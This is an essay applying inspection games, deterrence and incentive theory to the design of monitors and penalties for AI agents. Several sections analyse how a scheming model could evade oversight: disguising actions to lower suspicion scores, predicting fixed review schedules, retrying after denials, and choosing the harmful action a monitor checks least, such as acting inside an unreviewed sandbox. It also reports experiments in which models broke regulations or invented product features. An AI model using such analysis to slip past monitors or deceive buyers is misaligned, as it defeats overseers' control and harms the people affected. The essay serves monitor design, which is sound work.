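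The inspector also responds to incentives. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that answers questions and a second model, the auditor, that decides whether to check the answers. In equilibrium, the auditor checks with a probability equal to the first model's gain from misbehaving divided by the difference between that model's reward for a good answer and its reward for a bad answer that the auditor catches. If the gain is 1 and the difference is 5, the auditor checks 20% of answers. Doubling the difference to 10 halves the rate of checking but doesn't change the rate of misbehaviour, which depends only on the auditor's rewards.

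Avenhaus describes a solution in which the inspector commits to a policy in advance and announces it credibly. A program that examines every action can keep such a commitment more easily than a human reviewer, who gets tired.

### When deterrence applies to a model

Deterrence works only if the model can predict the response, cares about what it would lose, and decides by weighing that loss against what it would gain. It doesn't prevent honest mistakes, because an agent that believes the user wants every old branch deleted isn't weighing a gain against the risk of being caught. In a prompt injection, deterrence would have to work on the attacker, who loses little when a monitor blocks someone else's agent.

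A scheming model fits the game best, provided it values something the response can take away, such as continued access to a company's systems. If it expects its developer to replace it next month anyway, L may be small. Deterrence is weakest where the model has most to gain. If one success is worth 99 times what the model could lose, the monitor has to catch more than 99% of attempts to deter it.

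Penalties can also work without such reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues call a model "incentivized" towards a behaviour only if training makes that behaviour more likely. By this definition, blocking an action in everyday use affects the model's behaviour in later sessions only if the developer trains on the result.

Experiments show that some current models respond to stated penalties. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier for a simulated company. A regulation required a certified supplier, but the cheapest certified one cost $5,200 and an uncertified one cost $2,800. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the regulation every time when the prompt mentioned no fine. It obeyed 34% of the time when the prompt mentioned an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine, and every time when the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200.

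In the inspection game, the small fine only cancels the $2,400 saving, so L is zero. This explains why the fine didn't deter, but not why it was worse than no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of daycare centres, where parents picked up their children late more often once there was a fine, because they treated it as a price. Five of the twelve models obeyed every time despite the small fine, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

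The company would have paid these fines, so the experiment measures how a model weighs costs on someone else's behalf. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model itself is the seller and loses sales if buyers complain. Models invented product features freely when this had no consequences, and did so much less when it reduced their sales. But this restraint depended on a note, sent after each fall in the seller's rating, that prompted the model to reconsider its actions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that letting agents punish one another did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. A team that relies on deterrence therefore has to test whether it works on its own model.

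### Matching the penalty to the harm

The classic argument for graded penalties is marginal deterrence, the idea that a worse offence should always carry a worse expected penalty. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, points out that if the law punishes both minor assault and murder with death, it gives an attacker no reason to stop short of murder.

Suppose an agent can do something slightly harmful for a gain of 2 or something very harmful for a gain of 5. The monitor catches each action half the time, and the harshest available response reduces the agent's payoff by 4.

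| Harmful action | Gain if it passes | Average result, penalty of 4 for both | Average result, penalties of 0.5 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | −1 | 0.75 |
| Large | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the small and large harms carry the same penalty, the agent chooses the large one. Reducing the penalty for the small harm makes it the better choice for the agent. This is an improvement only because the worst penalty is too weak to deter the large harm. If the system could impose a loss of more than 5, it could deter both.

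In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) find that authorities who monitor all acts at the same rate should punish less harmful acts lightly and legalise some very minor ones. Claude Code's exemption for edits inside the project folder has a similar effect, though its purpose is to avoid needless checks.

This argument supports grading responses by harm, which differs from grading them by suspicion. A system that responds mildly to low suspicion scores rewards an agent for looking innocent, even if the action would do enormous damage. Marginal deterrence requires the penalty to depend on the harm the action would do, which AgentTrust's risk levels are meant to reflect.

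### Steps, slopes and disguise

A second argument for graded responses is that they are harder to game. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) describes a salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Near the end of the month, a salesperson who has already reached the target, or has no hope of reaching it, may delay sales to get a head start on next month's target. A fixed commission on every sale removes this temptation because each sale earns the same amount whenever it is made.

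*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) proves that a linear pay scheme is optimal under certain conditions. The worker's aversion to risk must not change with wealth, and in one version of the model, the worker steers results that are subject to frequent, small random changes. Linear pay is optimal partly because the worker has many options and could use them to exploit a more complicated pay rule.

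That last condition fits an AI agent well, since it can choose among many actions and adjust as it goes. The other conditions fit less well, because nobody knows whether a model has a stable attitude to risk, and deleting a server's branches is not a small random change. The theory therefore supports gradually reducing an agent's permissions over a long series of minor flags more than it supports a partial response to one dangerous command.

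Strategic classification is the study of people who change what a classifier sees to get a better result. Suppose an agent loses 4 points if it is flagged, and 2 points for the effort of lowering an action's suspicion score by 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent will disguise any action that scores between 0.5 and 0.7, because it loses fewer points that way than by being flagged. If the response is graded instead, with a penalty that rises evenly from 0 points at a score of 0 to 4 points at a score of 1, lowering the score by 0.1 saves only 0.4 points, so disguise is never worthwhile.

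The advantage disappears if the model gives up little by disguising its actions. If it gives up 0.2 for each 0.1 reduction in an action's score, the graded response makes disguise worthwhile at every score, while the threshold does so only for actions that score above it.

The agent can also lower its score by behaving better, which is what the team wants. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) studies this choice between evasion and better behavior for people whose writing goes through an AI-text detector. It proves that the detector never makes anyone use AI more if evading it is impossible, or if the benefit of evading it doesn't grow as the text looks more artificial.

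The penalty that Yang and colleagues designed for sellers combines a slope with an allowance for false alarms:

penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. A complaint rate below τ, about 7.5% in the experiments, brings no penalty because honest sellers get some complaints too. Above τ, the penalty rises steadily. With λ at about 3.6, the most trusted sellers lose 4.6 times as much per excess complaint as the least trusted. Their penalty is steeper because buyers scrutinise them less, so each lie leads to fewer complaints. The same reasoning applies in the inspection game. If a good record halves the scrutiny of an agent and its catch rate falls from 20% to 10%, L has to rise from 4 to 9.

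Training a model hard for low suspicion scores from a monitor may also produce a model that looks safer without being safer. The problem resembles one of Holmström's examples, in which an employer can measure only the sum of useful work and worthless manipulation. Strong incentives increase both, so the employer should weaken them.

### Rare and severe penalties

Other results in economics favour extreme penalties. James Mirrlees showed that an employer that punishes workers very rarely and very harshly can do almost as well as one that can observe effort directly. If random variation in results follows a normal distribution, extremely bad results are far more likely from a lazy worker than from a diligent one, so they are strong evidence of laziness.

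We can apply this to a monitor with an open-ended scoring scale. Honest behaviour scores 0 on average and harmful behaviour 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The harmful agent gains 1 whether or not the system punishes it, and the table shows the smallest penalty that cancels this gain.

| Punish above a score of | Honest behaviour punished | Harmful behaviour punished | Penalty needed | Average loss to an honest agent |
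|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.4 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 47 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 759 | 0.02 |

As penalties become rarer and harsher, deterrence stays the same and the average loss to honest agents falls. But the required penalty soon becomes enormous. Mirrlees's proof assumes penalties can be unlimited, whereas the worst a developer can do to a model is probably to retrain it or shut it down. The proof also requires the employer to know exactly how likely extreme results are. A monitor that makes confident mistakes would punish honest agents far more often than in the table.

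The larger objection is that a penalty at a score of 4 leaves more than 99.8% of harmful actions unpunished. This is fine if the threat of a penalty prevents nearly all harmful actions, but disastrous if most of the harm comes from honest mistakes, which no threat can prevent.

In *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) reach a different result about extremes. They study games in which players interact repeatedly and see only noisy signals of what the others did, and show that the players need only the best and worst possible futures as rewards and punishments. They call this a "bang-bang" property.

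*Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains the idea with two partners who each choose to work or shirk. Each gets 2 per round if both work and 0 if both shirk. If only one shirks, that partner gets 3 and the other loses 1. Suppose a bad signal appears 1% of the time when both work and 90% of the time when one shirks. The partners could stop cooperating permanently after the first bad signal, or they could forgive most bad signals at random and stop at the first one they don't forgive.

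The discount factor in the next table is the weight the partners give each round relative to the previous one, so a higher discount factor means more patience.

| Discount factor | Average payoff, stop after first bad signal | Average payoff, best rate of forgiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.83 | 1.99 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.18 | 1.99 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the partners forgive about 94% of bad signals. Stopping permanently after the first bad signal becomes worse as they grow more patient, because a false alarm will eventually occur and they lose everything that would have followed. This is a reason not to end an agent's long-term access after a single flag.

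The bang-bang result means that extreme futures are sufficient, but it doesn't show that they are better than moderate ones. Wolitzky notes that the partners could instead stop cooperating for a limited time after every bad signal, with equally good results. The result also requires either continuous signals or a source of randomness that everyone can see, so a monitor that gives only a few distinct verdicts would need the randomness. In a single session, a partial response can preserve useful work that would be lost if the only options were full access and none.

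*Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) models the oversight of an AI agent under noisy audits as a repeated game. The overseer can leave the agent's access alone or impose a restriction, such as requesting evidence, moving the agent to a sandbox, retraining it or revoking permissions. These differ greatly in how much work they interrupt, so the restriction can be mild even when the overseer has only two options.

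### What randomness adds

For a single action with a known probability of harm, choosing the response at random never lowers the expected loss. Randomness helps when the agent could otherwise predict which actions the system will review. With G = 1 and L = 4, perfectly reviewing a random quarter of actions deters the agent, because the 25% catch rate exceeds the 20% needed. Reviewing every fourth action catches the same share of unplanned mistakes but doesn't deter an agent that can work out which actions will be reviewed.

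Avenhaus gives the example of ticket inspections in Munich. If passengers care only about money, inspectors need to check them with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, so a €3 fare and a €60 fine require checks on 5% of trips. The actual figures roughly satisfied this rule, but the inspections still lost money. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because the checks weren't truly random and habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors.

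Random thresholds can also give an all-or-nothing response the incentives of a graded one. If the system picks a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1 for each action, the probability of a block equals the score. With a loss of 4 per flag, the expected loss rises linearly with the score, from 0 to 4, as in the graded example above. But an action with a 50% probability of harm would run half the time, losing about 250 minutes on average in the branch example, compared with 5 for a block. It is safer to block everything above the usual threshold and add random checks below it.

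There is less reason to randomise the penalty after the evidence has been collected. Holmström explains that in the standard model, making a worker's pay depend partly on chance only adds risk, which the employer has to compensate the worker for. The best mix of random checks and graded penalties for an AI monitor isn't known. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal audit policies but leaves noisy checks and richer penalties for future work.

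### Why retries need a limit

Each extra chance makes it likelier that a harmful action gets through. If every check independently catches a bad act 90% of the time, three chances let one through with probability

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

To keep this below 5%, each check would have to catch more than 98.3%. The monitor and the task limit what resampling alone can achieve, but an agent that learns from each refusal could do better than the calculation suggests, because the calculation treats attempts as independent.

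Stigler uses the same formula to show that a criminal who offends often is likely to get caught at least once. Repetition works against the criminal because one conviction is enough to stop the offences. But if an agent can retry after a refusal without consequences, each attempt gives it another chance to succeed.

Retries weaken deterrence as well. Suppose the agent stops once it succeeds, and loses L only if the monitor catches all n attempts. The monitor then deters it when

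qⁿ > G / (G + L)

With G = 1 and L = 0.25, the right-hand side is 80%. A monitor that catches 90% of attempts deters an agent that has one chance, and barely deters one that has two, since 0.9² is 81%. With three chances, 0.9³ is 73% and trying becomes worthwhile. If L is 4, the agent would need 16 chances before trying became worthwhile. A system that gives agents more retries therefore needs either a better monitor or a stronger response at the end.

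Codex stops a run after repeated denials, and Trębacz and colleagues say one reason is to make attempts to game the reviewer less likely. OpenAI also watches for such attempts. The limit also ends loops in which an honest agent can't find an acceptable route.

### What to reveal

Anthropic's remark about Fable 5 that "visible safeguards can be probed", quoted by Willison, applies to models as well as users. A hidden safeguard reveals less, but it can't deter anyone who doesn't expect it, and it may lose its advantage when people find out about it.

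Deterrence depends on the agent expecting checks and consequences, so a team can announce that it reviews a random share of sessions and that a confirmed violation ends the agent's access. It can keep private which sessions it will review and the exact threshold. It is harder to decide whether to explain a denial, because the explanation helps both honest and scheming agents.

Gemini 3 Flash's results suggest that announcing a weak penalty can be worse than announcing none. Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of fines out of the prompt for models that treat fines as a business expense. Evidence of enforcement helped much more. Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time when the prompt described a softly worded rule and a small fine, and 92% of the time when the prompt also mentioned that another company had been fined.

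Openness is safest when the monitor covers everything that matters, because an agent that adapts will prefer whatever the monitor checks least. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions of nine kinds but only 10% of a tenth kind. If all ten kinds are equally common, it catches 82% of harmful actions overall. But a scheming model could choose the tenth kind every time, and deterring it would require L to be more than nine times G.

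Auto-review has a gap of this kind. A scheming model could act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't examine its actions, so a penalty for denials couldn't deter it there. Trębacz and colleagues therefore say that protection against scheming also requires other methods, including monitoring the model's written reasoning.
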